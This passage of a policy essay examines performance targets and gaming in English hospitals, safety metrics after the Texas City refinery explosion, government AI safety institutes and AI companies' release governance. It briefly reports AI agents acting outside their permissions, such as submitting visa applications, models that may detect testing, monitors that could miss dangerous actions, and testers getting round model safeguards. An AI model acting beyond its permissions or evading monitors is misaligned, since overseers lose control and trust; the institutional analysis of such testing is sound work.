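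Scotland shared England's health policy until 1999, when it gained control of its own health service. It kept a 12-month guarantee but attached no comparable penalties. Propper, Sutton and colleagues (2007), in *Did 'targets and terror' Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?*, used this difference as a natural experiment. They compared how waiting times changed in the two countries between the late 1990s and 2003/04, so that anything affecting both equally would cancel out.

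| Patients on the list who had waited | Fall in England relative to Scotland | Fall as a proportion of the 1997 level, using the lower estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Over 6 months | 6 to 9 percentage points | about 20% |
| Over 9 months | 4 to 7 points | about 35% |
| Over 12 months | 3 to 5 points | about 60% |

The ranges come from three datasets. The two countries had been changing in similar ways before the targets began. The effect remained, though it was often smaller, when Propper and colleagues adjusted for spending, staff numbers or the population's health.

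Some of the reported improvement in English hospital waiting times may not have been real. By the deadline in March 2003, the official list showed almost nobody waiting over a year. Officials did not judge managers on the records of patients whom hospitals eventually admitted, and in those records the share who had waited over a year never fell below 2.4%. Part of that gap comes from different ways of counting patients who postponed their treatment. But the admission records also show a clear improvement relative to Scotland, so hospitals cannot have produced all of it by altering the list.

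Scotland's figures were misleading too, even without the terror. Its published list left out patients with certain codes, such as those who had turned down a treatment date or whom doctors considered a low priority. These patients made up 28% of everyone waiting in December 2002. Scotland appeared to have met its 12-month guarantee only because it excluded them.

The study can't show whether falling targets, penalties or published hospital figures worked, because England introduced all three together. Its data also couldn't show whether other care got worse.

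Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, looked for that sort of damage. The reported gains were large. The share of patients who spent more than four hours in emergency departments fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% by the spring of 2004. Ambulance services had to reach 75% of life-threatening calls within eight minutes. Some had managed only 40% before the star ratings, and afterwards even the worst managed nearly 70%.

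They then collected evidence of gaming from inspectors, auditors, doctors' surveys and a parliamentary committee:

- A third of ambulance services had "corrected" response times to bring them under eight minutes. In some records there was a spike of calls at exactly eight minutes and very few just after.
- Some hospitals kept patients waiting in ambulances outside until staff could see them within four hours.
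- Hospitals brought in extra staff and cancelled operations during the weeks when officials measured emergency waits.
- One hospital met its target for new eye patients by delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. At least 25 patients lost their sight over two years.

In the studies that Bevan and Hood cite, between 7% and 33% of organisations had gamed the figures. Nobody had audited the whole system, so Bevan and Hood could not say how much of the improvement was real. Patients' accounts provide a rough check. In 2004/05 hospitals reported that 96% of emergency patients left within four hours, but only 77% of patients in a survey said they had left within that time.

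Kelman and Friedman reached a more positive conclusion in *Performance Improvement and Performance Dysfunction* (2009), which studied the four-hour target from 2003 to 2006 in all 155 trusts that ran English hospitals. Waiting times improved dramatically, and they found no evidence of the harmful side effects critics had predicted.

These findings conflict less than they seem to. Bevan and Hood gathered cases, which can prove that gaming happened but not how much it mattered overall. Kelman and Friedman looked for effects across every trust, where a few bad cases might not show up. They also examined only one target, and the eye patients lost their sight because of a different one. Together, the studies suggest that English patients did get treated faster, but that some of them suffered serious harm in parts of their care that nobody was measuring. In New Zealand too, Tenbensel and colleagues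 found that staff in at least four health districts had gamed a six-hour emergency target, in some cases by moving patients to short-stay units that existed only in name.

Hospital waiting times were unusually well suited to targets. Almost everyone agreed that the waits were too long, and *Incentives and targets in hospital care* (2010), a follow-up by the same economists, suggests that targets may work where such agreement exists. Days on a list are also easy to count, and each hospital has thousands of patients. Those patients know how long they waited, so outsiders have a way to catch false figures.

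### Nigerian civil servants and foreign aid

Two large studies of government work suggest the opposite. In *Management of Bureaucrats and Public Service Delivery* (2018), Imran Rasul and Daniel Rogger combined engineers' inspections of more than 4,700 public projects in Nigeria with a survey of management in the 63 organisations responsible for them. Many of the projects were small, such as boreholes, and 38% never started.

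Organisations that scored one standard deviation higher on staff autonomy, roughly the gap between an average organisation and one in the top sixth, had an 18% higher project completion rate. Those that scored one standard deviation higher on incentives and monitoring had a 14% lower rate.

This finding doesn't fit easily with the simple rule that targets suit measurable work, because an engineer can easily see whether a borehole exists. Monitoring may have taken up time in paperwork, or managers may have monitored staff most closely where projects were already failing. Rasul and Rogger compared organisations doing similar types of work, which makes the second explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out. With Martin Williams, they later studied more than 3,600 tasks in Ghana's civil service and found the same general pattern, although the link between monitoring and poor completion was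 weaker for tasks that officials could define clearly in advance.

Dan Honig's *Navigation by Judgment* (2018) examines the same question in foreign aid. It uses evaluations of more than 14,000 projects from nine aid agencies, and eight case studies that pair similar projects under different management. Some agencies let field staff decide how to run a project, while others control them from headquarters through measurable goals. Honig found that field staff's judgment was most valuable in unpredictable places and on projects whose results were hard to measure, such as helping a ministry govern better. When the project is building a road, headquarters can specify the work and count the kilometres, so tight control does less harm.

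Most of the evaluations come from the aid agencies, which may define success differently. This affects Honig's main comparison less, because it measures how much each agency's results worsen as conditions become less predictable. The agencies also differ in other ways, such as how much political pressure their legislatures put on them, so autonomy may not explain the whole difference.

### The injury rate at Texas City

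Managers in the English hospitals distorted a good measure, whereas BP relied on an accurate measure of the wrong danger at its Texas City oil refinery.

On 23 March 2005, operators restarting part of BP's Texas City refinery overfilled a tower with flammable liquid. The liquid escaped through a vent and formed a vapour cloud that exploded, killing 15 workers and injuring about 180 people. BP set up an independent panel under James Baker, a former US secretary of state, to examine safety at its five American refineries. The panel reported in January 2007 that BP had taken falling injury rates as a sign that its refineries were controlling the danger of fires, explosions and toxic releases, and that this had given the company a "false sense of confidence".

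Injury rates mostly reflect frequent accidents such as falls and cuts, which workers can prevent by wearing the right boots and holding the handrail. Those precautions don't stop a tower from overflowing. The rate is statistically reliable because minor injuries are common, but it has little connection with the rare event that can kill 15 people.

An AI company could make the same mistake. It might halve the rate at which its chatbot gives users harmful advice and learn nothing about whether its agents would break out of a test environment. A government could be misled too if it relied on incident databases whose entries are mostly about fake images and biased decisions. Those harms matter, but a fall in them is poor evidence that a catastrophic cyberattack has become less likely.

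The Baker panel recommended that BP track warning signs as well as accidents. In 2010 the American Petroleum Institute, an industry body, published a standard with four tiers of measures. The right-hand column below is only an illustration of how these tiers might apply to AI safety.

| Refinery measure | A possible AI equivalent |
|---|---|
| A large release of hazardous material | An AI agent breaks into an outside organisation and causes serious damage |
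| A smaller release | An agent acts outside its permissions but does little harm |
| A safety device has to operate | A monitoring system blocks a dangerous action at the last moment |
| Overdue inspections and repairs | Known weaknesses in the monitoring that nobody has fixed |

The 20 visa applications that Anthropic's agents submitted to the State Department would belong in the second row. Events in the lower rows should be much more common than disasters, so a change in their number can be informative within a year. If 400 is the normal number of blocked actions, chance would not explain a fall to 200. The monitor could still be failing to detect actions it used to block, so somebody has to test it as well.

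Setting a target for these warning signs would probably make them unreliable, because staff who must reduce near misses can most easily lower the count by not reporting them. American aviation avoids this problem by having NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines, collect confidential reports. The regulator usually waives penalties for pilots who promptly report unintentional violations.

### Which AI safety work could have targets

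Targets seem to have helped most in English hospitals, where people agreed on the goal, the measure was close to it, and outsiders could check the figures. They did harm when managers moved effort away from work that wasn't measured, as the multitask model predicts. In the aid projects Honig studied, tight control was most damaging where conditions were unpredictable and results were hard to measure.

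Some AI safety work can be timed, as hospital waits can. A clearinghouse like Gold Eagle can record the date of each confirmed flaw, the developer can record the date of the fix, and an outside team can check whether the fix works. Response times for company breach reports can be measured in a similar way. A target in either area is likely to do some good if auditors check a sample of cases and somebody monitors the work that has no target. Otherwise developers may fix minor flaws on time while a hard one stays open, much as the eye hospital neglected its follow-up appointments.

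The work most specific to frontier AI is more like Honig's difficult projects, with the type of risk seen at Texas City. Testers are trying to prevent events too rare to count. They look for abilities that nobody has thought to list, in models that may detect that they are being tested. A quota of evaluations would push testers towards familiar tests with quick results. For this work, the evidence favours giving experienced staff room to follow up what they find, though it is indirect because none of the field studies covered AI testers.

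It is unclear how severe the penalties for missing a target need to be. The English results came from a system that threatened managers' jobs, and the comparison with Scotland suggests that targets without consequences achieve much less. But the Health Foundation's *On targets* advises the NHS to rely less on penalties, help local services build the ability to improve, and review each target regularly. For AI, an agency could publish repair times for a year before penalising anyone, and ask a sample of hospitals and utilities when a working fix reached them. If their dates were much later than the official ones, the agency would know to correct the measure before putting anyone's job at risk.

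## Where governments place their AI safety institutes

Where a government places its AI safety institute partly determines whether testers get access to models and whether anyone acts on their findings. Testers in a ministry can reach ministers quickly, but ministers can also pressure them. Companies may be more willing to share with a standards agency because it cannot punish them. A regulator can demand access, but companies may then volunteer no more than the law requires.

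Britain, the United States and the European Union have each chosen a different one of these options. The table compares them as they stood in early December 2026.

| | UK AISI | CAISI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home | A ministry | NIST, the standards agency in the Commerce Department | The European Commission's digital department |
| Legal basis | Ministers' decision, no statute | Commerce Department decision, with yearly funds from Congress | Commission decision, with powers from the EU's AI Act |
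| Money | About $80 million a year, with £120 million more promised | $10 million a year | Part of the Commission's budget |
| Staff | Over 100 technical staff | Few, with no permanent director | More than 125 in 2025, many of them not testers |
| Power over companies | None | None | Can demand information, test models, restrict them and impose fines |
| Security links | Joint work with the National Cyber Security Centre | Chairs a taskforce that includes the NSA | Weak, because member states run the intelligence services |

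### Britain's route from taskforce to ministry

In April 2023 Rishi Sunak's government announced £100 million for a taskforce on large AI models, which it compared to the one that had bought Britain's COVID-19 vaccines. Its chairman, the technology investor Ian Hogarth, reported to the prime minister and the technology secretary, and recruited researchers from companies and universities. In November the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). The process took about seven months, partly because ministers didn't need a new law.

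After joining a ministry, the AI Security Institute kept some of the taskforce's ways of working. It tells job applicants that its unusual structure lets it "operate like a startup", and its technical staff include senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

Britain's AI Security Institute also kept its connection to the prime minister. According to the encyclopaedia article *AI Security Institute*, in early 2026 its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, was also the prime minister's AI adviser. Its director, Adam Beaumont, had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's signals-intelligence agency. On 30 November 2026 Downing Street published a four-page letter that the AI Security Institute (2026) had sent to Andy Burnham the day before. Few technical offices inside a ministry write publicly to the prime minister. But if the connection rests on Leung holding both jobs, it could end when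 she leaves either one.

The ministry has been less stable than the institute. DSIT was still the institute's parent department in June 2026, but by October the government had reorganised its departments. That month the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, gave a speech on AI security, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026), on behalf of the Cabinet Office and a new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. The Cabinet Office published the accompanying announcement, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), jointly with the institute and the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of GCHQ.

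DSIT said in its annual report for 2025–26 that the AI Security Institute had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models and had access agreements with the major developers. Researchers elsewhere use Inspect, the institute's free software for running tests. Its staff also publish findings on named models. The World Internet Conference cites their evaluation of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview as evidence that frontier models can carry out multi-step cyberattacks on their own, at least in undefended test networks. The institute also funds outside research through the Alignment Project, whose total funding it says had reached £27 million by February 2026.

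### Losing access to American models

Britain's agreements with developers turned out to depend on the US government. The Trump administration blocked testing bodies outside the United States from the newest American models, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. On 12 October 2026 Narayan announced that UK AISI had resumed testing, including on Google's Gemini 4 Argon. This followed work with developers and the US government, according to the text of the British announcement in WAM's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026).

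The arrangement may not be secure. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* points out that Order 14409 gives the US government a preview of the most capable models before any other "trusted partner". The administration finalised the framework for these previews in early August, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, but the framework was still secret in October. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) wrote that it was unknown whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

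Placing the institute elsewhere in the British government would not have prevented the interruption, because the block came from the US government. A law requiring a test before a model went on sale in Britain might have helped a little, by giving American companies a commercial reason to ask their own government for permission. But the US government could still have refused, and a company might have decided that the British market was not worth the trouble.

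No such law exists. ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* quotes Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body on technology and society, who found "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers" in the October announcement. The government did promise its own AI safety institute an additional £120 million ahead of the Budget on 28 October, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. That is roughly two years' spending at the institute's current rate, so its effect depends on how many years it has to cover.

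Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes the institute as "treading a delicate path" while calls for regulation grow. Companies let its staff in partly because it cannot penalise them. If ministers gave it the power to stop a release, companies would have to let its staff in, but their engineers might speak less openly. To avoid this problem, the Commons business committee has proposed leaving testing with UK AISI and giving enforcement to a separate regulator. This would only partly work, because a company that knows its test results will go to a regulator has much the same reason to be careful.

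### America's small centre in a standards agency

The Biden administration put its AI Safety Institute in NIST in November 2023. NIST had long experience of measurement and no enforcement powers, so companies had little to fear from it. Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements with the institute in August 2024. That autumn the American and British institutes jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, and published their findings. The American institute reported that it could routinely get round the safeguards on the Claude model.

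In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and kept it inside NIST. "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards," he said in the statement from the U.S. Department of Commerce. The centre kept its voluntary agreements and its job of testing models for national security risks, and it gained work on foreign models and on promoting American ones. In March, NIST (2026) listed five focus areas for the centre, and the first two were supporting the adoption of AI in the American economy and shaping international conditions in favour of American AI.

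The centre has since changed its name again, to include Trump's term "super intelligence". NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* sets out its duties under the new name. These include leading unclassified evaluations, with a focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. These two duties conflict, as the old Atomic Energy Commission's did. If the centre finds a serious danger in an American model, publishing the finding could give a foreign government grounds for the regulation that the centre is supposed to oppose.

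In May 2026 Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let CAISI test their models before release, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Anthropic and OpenAI had already signed up, so this very small office now has to keep up with five developers. *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), a letter from members of Congress, says that Congress gave NIST $1.85 billion, including $55 million for AI, of which $10 million was for CAISI. CAISI's share is about 0.5% of NIST's budget. IFP, a Washington think tank, puts CAISI's operating budget at $15 million and considers even that too little for its tasks.

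The centre has also had trouble keeping a director. An Associated Press investigation, published in La Nación as *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, found that one director lost the job within days of being hired in April 2026, and that the next resigned after a few months. The head of NIST is now also the centre's acting director. The AP also found that the centre had stopped publishing its research, and that members of Congress began asking why in August. An assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June, still appears on the centre's web page.

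In November two former officials told the AP that CAISI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office (PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) also carried the story). Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress findings that embarrass the technology industry. Others think that closeness to the president might bring CAISI more attention and money. The British case gives some support to the second view, since UK AISI has benefited from its direct line to the prime minister. But UK AISI publishes a good deal, so outsiders can compare its findings with what ministers say, while they currently have nothing recent from CAISI to compare.

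Much of the government's most sensitive testing now happens outside CAISI, in the classified process that CISA, the Treasury and the NSA share. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, noted that CISA had lost a third of its staff and had no Senate-confirmed leader. CAISI's unclassified testing could still be valuable because CAISI is the only one of these bodies that could easily explain its methods to outside scientists, but it can't do so while it publishes nothing.

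### The TRAINS taskforce

CAISI also chairs the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, which is meant to connect it with the agencies that hold secret expertise. The Commerce Department announced the taskforce in November 2024, shortly after President Biden's national security memorandum on AI. The first members came from the Pentagon, including the NSA; the Energy Department and ten of its laboratories; the Department of Homeland Security, including CISA; and the National Institutes of Health. They were to develop test methods and assess risks together, and to run exercises in which experts attack a model to find its weaknesses.

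This design is useful because people who know how to test a chatbot probably don't know which details of a weapon design are dangerous, and weapons scientists may never have tested a chatbot. In Provan and Kenis's terms, the taskforce is a network with a lead organisation.

TRAINS continued after the administration that created it left office. It had kept expanding under CAISI and had participants from more than ten agencies, according to a note added in May 2026 to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. The number of agencies measures only inputs. NIST does not list joint tests or models that companies changed because of them, and most of the results would presumably be classified anyway.

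The taskforce's position probably weakened a month after that note. Under Biden's memorandum, agencies had to share their test results with the institute that chaired TRAINS. Order 14409 gave the classified process to three other bodies, two of which had been members of the taskforce from the start. Members can still cooperate through TRAINS, but if the NSA director decides which models cross the threshold, a company with a problem has more reason to contact him than the taskforce's chair, who is currently an acting director and also runs another agency.

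### The EU's testers with the power to fine

The European Commission, the EU's executive, set up the AI Office by a decision in January 2024. Only some of its staff work on safety. Others promote research and encourage businesses to use AI, so the office both promotes and regulates AI. Its powers come from the AI Act, a 2024 law that binds any company putting a model on the European market, wherever the company is based.

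The Act's strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ elementary calculations, a threshold the Commission can change. Developers must test these models, reduce serious risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025 for new models, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. Developers of models already on the market by August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

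Suppose Halden sells its model in Europe, and reports suggest that the model can attack water utilities. The office can first demand documents and test results. If these don't show whether the reports are right, the office can test the model itself or appoint outside experts to do so, and Halden must give the testers access. A panel of independent scientists can also send the office a formal alert that a model may be dangerous. If the tests confirm a serious risk, the Commission can require Halden to reduce the risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the market.

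A refusal could cost Halden a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum would be €60 million on a turnover of €2 billion, and €15 million on a turnover of €200 million, since 3% of that is only €6 million. Halden can ask the EU's Court of Justice to cancel or reduce the fine, which gives it a protection against political misuse that it wouldn't have with an informal phone call from the White House.

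The office's legal powers don't give it technical skill, so the Commission turned to outside contractors for about €9 million of help with testing for risks such as cyberattacks and loss of control. Hiring contractors is quicker than recruiting experts on civil service terms, but contractors take some of their knowledge with them when the contract ends. The office also has no intelligence service of its own to tell it what attackers are trying.

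The Act's reach is also limited. Halden could avoid the rules by keeping the model out of Europe, and criminals elsewhere could still use it against a European water company. The office's powers are best suited to models already on sale, whereas UK AISI and CAISI concentrate on models before release, when fixing a flaw protects everyone. The threat of enforcement may still have encouraged companies to cooperate. Most of the leading American developers signed the voluntary code of practice of July 2025, which gives companies a recognised way to show that they comply, but Meta refused. The office has had enforcement powers for only four months, so it is too early to tell whether it can get information from an unwilling company.

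### Institutes built from other institutions

Some governments involve many ministries in their institute. Japan launched its AI Safety Institute in February 2024 inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body under the economy ministry. About ten ministries and offices take part, including those for defence, foreign affairs and the police, along with several national research institutes. The institute writes guides to evaluating AI and coordinates research, but has no regulatory powers. In Provan and Kenis's terms, it is close to a separate network office, though it also does technical work. Taking part gives every ministry a reason to use the institute's guidance, but it also means that a small staff must satisfy many officials, and a controversial finding could offend at least one of them.

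India's government announced the IndiaAI Safety Institute in January 2025. Its hub is the electronics and IT ministry's IndiaAI programme, and its spokes are universities and other research bodies that take on particular projects, such as detecting deepfakes or reducing bias. This arrangement lets a country whose specialists are scattered start quickly, because they don't have to change employers. It is less suited to urgent work on unreleased models, because each additional university increases the risk that details will leak.

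China presented its AI Safety and Development Association to foreign officials at the Paris AI summit in February 2025. The association brings together existing institutions, including Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and a research academy under the industry ministry. It has mainly represented China in international discussions, while its members continue their own testing. Beijing also has a separate institute, Beijing-AISI, whose director, Zeng Yi, co-led the World Internet Conference's index of national readiness. The association's structure lets Chinese experts cooperate abroad without the government putting one institution in charge at home. However, if a foreign tester finds a flaw in a Chinese model, the association may not be able to get it fixed.

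All three forms make it easier to include people, but they also make it less clear who decides. This lack of clarity matters a great deal in an emergency like Halden's ninth day, though it matters little when the task is writing a guide to test methods.

### The international network

Ten governments launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco in November 2024: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. The American institute was the first chair. The members agreed on a mission statement and principles for assessing the risks of advanced AI, neither of which obliged them to share models or act on one another's warnings. Some governments and foundations also promised about $11 million for research on AI-generated content.

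In December 2025 the network's members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain took over as coordinator. The new name leaves out "safety", which the American and British governments had already dropped from the names of their own institutes. It also describes fairly accurately what the network does, which is to work out how to test models.

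| Joint test | Led by | What the members tested | Main lesson |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | United States, Britain, Singapore | An open model from Meta on knowledge, invented facts and several languages | Small differences in method can change a score |
| June 2025 | Singapore, Japan | Two open models in ten languages | Safeguards were often somewhat weaker outside English |
| July 2025 | Singapore, Britain | AI agents on data leaks, fraud and cyberattacks | Testers need to read an agent's steps as well as its final result |

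Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies agent tests, gave the AP the example of an agent that books a flight. A test that checks only the booking would miss a serious mistake the agent made along the way. If ten institutes agreed to record every step in the same format, they could reuse one another's results instead of each repeating the test.

These exercises used public models, so members didn't have to share secrets or ask a company's permission, but they can't show how the network would handle a dangerous model before release. The American block on foreign testers suggests that national security would come first. Neither China nor India was among the founders, although the Beijing-based World Internet Conference also wants countries to coordinate tests so that the evidence is comparable. In February 2026 the network published a note on what its members agreed on about evaluations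 and what remained unresolved. Shared methods are a modest result, but they don't require members to trust one another with secrets, which may be why this part of the work has continued.

### What outside reviews have examined

In May 2024 the Commons science committee reported concern that developers had not given the British institute the access to unreleased models they had promised at the Bletchley Park summit. It wanted the government to name any that had refused. In November 2026 its successor again found that Britain had no power to demand access. The committees examined testers' access, which the institute needs to be useful but which is weak evidence of what it achieves.

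Researchers have mostly described the institutes rather than assessed their results. In *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), Renan Araujo, Kristina Fort and Oliver Guest compared the British, American and Japanese institutes. They found that all three were technical government institutions without regulatory powers, and warned that such institutes might duplicate the work of standards organisations or get too close to industry. The European Court of Auditors examined the Commission's AI policy in May 2024, but it focused on investment, and the AI Office was only a few months old.

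None of these reviews shows whether testing by an institute led companies to release safer models, let alone whether it reduced harm to people. The British institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 comes closest. It compares only two models, released six months apart, and reports that the institute's experts needed about 40 times as long to get round the later model's safeguards against biological misuse. The institute's testing may not have caused that improvement, because the developer had its own safety staff and commercial reasons to strengthen the safeguards. According to the same report, the institute's experts found ways round the safeguards of every system they tested.

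An auditor could estimate the institute's own contribution more accurately. Before a test, the company would give the auditor a sealed list of the flaws it already knew about. Suppose the institute then reports 60 serious flaws and the company fixes 45 of them before release. If 30 of those 45 were on the sealed list, the institute can claim credit for discovering at most 15. It might deserve some credit for the other 30 if its report persuaded the company to fix them sooner, but claiming full credit for all 45 would overstate its contribution. This check would cost little and wouldn't require publishing the flaws. The EU could presumably require companies to take part, whereas UK AISI and CAISI would have to ask them.

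The months in which Washington blocked foreign testers also don't provide a reliable comparison between models with and without British tests. There were too few models, and companies were tightening their safeguards at the same time because of their own security incidents.

### Independence, access and changes of government

Institutes with no legal protection have survived changes of government better than one might expect. When Labour replaced the Conservatives in July 2024, the new ministers kept the British institute. In February 2025 they renamed it and focused it more on crime and national security, but its testing continued. It has also survived a change of prime minister and, apparently, the reorganisation of its parent department. Peter Kyle, Labour's first technology secretary, said in November 2024 that he would make the institute more independent of ministers and make its agreements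 with companies legally binding. Two years later neither had happened, but the institute had grown.

The American institute also survived, although Trump revoked the executive order behind it on his first day in office. Its place in NIST probably helped, because NIST has its own statute and budget. But being in NIST did far less to protect the institute's work, which officials could weaken without abolishing the institute. Since 2025 it has been given new names and duties, lost its directors and stopped publishing.

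The EU's approach is much slower and harder to reverse. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and could not fine developers of general-purpose models until more than five years later. A government that relied on this route alone would have had no official tests of the first models able to do serious damage. But a new Commission president cannot cancel the Act's duties by order, because the European Parliament and the member states would have to change the law. The office itself is less secure because the Act gives the powers to the Commission, which could move the staff, merge the office with another or leave posts empty, as the Pentagon did with its Responsible AI division.

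Britain's record suggests that a government which needs testers soon should start with a small team that has direct access to its leader, then add legal powers once the team knows what access it needs. The legal powers are easy to postpone, because a bill looks less urgent each year that the voluntary agreements work. When those agreements fail, as they did in 2026, ministers need the goodwill of the same companies and the same foreign government to restore them.

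An institute's independence may depend less on which part of government it belongs to than on whether it has to publish. A minister, a standards director or a president's adviser can privately discourage an awkward finding. A law could require each institute to publish a summary of every test within, say, 90 days of a model's release, and require an outside scientist to confirm that anything omitted was left out for security and not to avoid embarrassment. Companies would probably accept this more readily than a regulator with power over releases, and CAISI's silence in 2026 would have broken such a law.

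## How AI companies divide responsibility for safety

Government testers usually see a model late, and mostly with the developer's permission. By the time CAISI or UK AISI starts testing Halden's new model, Halden's staff have chosen its training data, seen its early test results and perhaps used it in their own work for weeks. Someone at Halden therefore has to be able to hold the model back, with someone else able to check whether that person is doing the job.

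### Three lines of defence

Banks have a standard way to divide this work, called the three lines of defence. The first line is the people whose work creates the risk, such as the staff who approve loans, and who must also control it day to day. The second line, usually a risk or compliance department, sets limits for the first and monitors whether it keeps to them. The third line is internal audit, which checks whether the other two do what they claim and reports to the board as well as to managers.

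At Halden, the researchers who train the model and run the first safety tests would be the first line. A risk team in the second line would decide how much hacking ability is too much and check that the tests could detect that level. An auditor would later ask whether the risk team saw the result about the water utilities and what the team did next.

*Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022) suggests how AI companies could adopt the model. It argues that the model would expose risks that nobody covers, make existing safety work more effective and give boards better information about what managers are doing. These expectations are sensible, but they draw on mixed experience in other industries. A British parliamentary commission on banking standards concluded in 2013 that the three lines had given banks "a wholly misplaced sense of security". Risk and audit staff had lacked the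 status to challenge the staff who brought in revenue. An AI company could easily have the same problem, since its researchers are highly paid and hard to replace.

### What the EU code asks for

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI contains a more detailed version of the same idea. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, wrote ten commitments on safety and security for the developers of the most capable models. In the eighth, a company commits to allocating responsibility for systemic risk at every level of the organisation. It has to assign four jobs:

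| Job | Who would normally do it | Closest line of defence |
|---|---|---|
| Own the risk and manage it, including when something goes wrong | Executives such as the heads of research or product | First |
| Support and monitor the people who own it | An executive such as a chief risk officer | Second |
| Give assurance that the process works | Internal audit or an outside assessor | Third |
| Oversee all of this | A committee of the board or another independent body | Above all three |

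The executive who monitors the risk should not also run the research or product work that creates it. The company has to give each of these people enough staff, money, information and computing power, and promote a culture in which employees can raise concerns.

This commitment divides accountability among several leads, each answerable for a different job, rather than giving it all to one. It also calls for a board committee to look at the whole. A signatory that assigned all four jobs on paper and gave the monitor no staff would break the commitment, but the EU AI Office would have to look inside the company to find out.

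### Who can stop a release

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each published rules for deciding whether a model is safe enough to release. The rules differ a good deal in who makes the final decision.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main document | Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 (July 2026) | Frontier Safety Framework (February 2025, revised that September) |
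| Who reviews the evidence | Safety Advisory Group, made up of staff | In-house experts, then the Responsible Scaling Officer | Internal councils on safety and responsibility |
| Who decides | The chief executive or a person he designates | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The relevant council |
| Who can step in from above | The board, through its Safety and Security Committee | The board, with a separate trust in some cases | Google's senior management |

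At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations but the chief executive decides, so the group cannot stop a release by itself. The Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards or halt a release, under commitments that OpenAI made to the attorneys general of California and Delaware in October 2025. The committee is part of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. Its chairman, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the foundation's board but not the company's, which gives him some independence from the people who want to release the product. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI would rewrite its safety rules, so this division of responsibility may change.

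Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Officer, who carries out its policy. The officer approves decisions to develop or deploy models, reviews major contracts, handles reports that staff have broken the policy, and checks whether the work has enough resources. The chief executive and the officer must both approve the risk reports that the company publishes every three to six months. Either can presumably block a decision, although the policy has no procedure for resolving a disagreement between them. The policy also doesn't specify who the officer reports to.

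The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can appoint a majority of the directors, normally learn of a risk report after the two executives have approved it. They must also approve it themselves when the company relies heavily on a marginal risk argument, which holds that a dangerous model adds little danger because rivals already have similar ones. Requiring their approval makes sense here because any company in a race will find this argument attractive.

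In October 2024 Anthropic made Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer, its Responsible Scaling Officer. A senior scientist understands the evidence and is hard to ignore. But a person who holds both jobs belongs to both the first and second lines of defence, an overlap the EU code tries to prevent. Mowshowitz makes a related complaint about the policy as a whole, that Anthropic promises to make a good argument for safety and then decides for itself what a good argument is.

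Google DeepMind relies on committees. If a model reaches one of the "critical capability levels" in its safety framework, the developers write a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that the model is safe enough for a particular use. The model becomes generally available only after the appropriate governance body accepts it. The February 2025 framework names three councils that might do this, two in Google DeepMind and one in Google. The September revision extended the reviews to some large deployments inside the company. A council brings in more expertise than one officer, but outsiders cannot easily tell who would have to explain a mistake. All three councils also ultimately answer to the managers of a company that sells the models, and Google has no equivalent of Anthropic's trust.

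Two episodes from OpenAI's history show how weak a formal power to stop a release can be. In late 2022 Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 with some Bing users in India. A joint safety board of the two companies was supposed to review such launches, but Microsoft later confirmed to the New York Times that the board had not reviewed this one beforehand. In November 2023 OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive. Most of the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. The directors had full legal authority over him, but they couldn't use it without risking the collapse of the company. A safety committee that wanted to block a very valuable product might face similar pressure.

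### OpenAI's Superalignment team

OpenAI's first big attempt at a dedicated safety programme had most of what GAO would look for. In July 2023 the company announced a Superalignment team to work out how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, led it with Jan Leike, the head of alignment research. They aimed to solve the core technical problems within four years. They planned to build an automated researcher of roughly human ability, check that it was trustworthy, and let it do much of the remaining work. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then.

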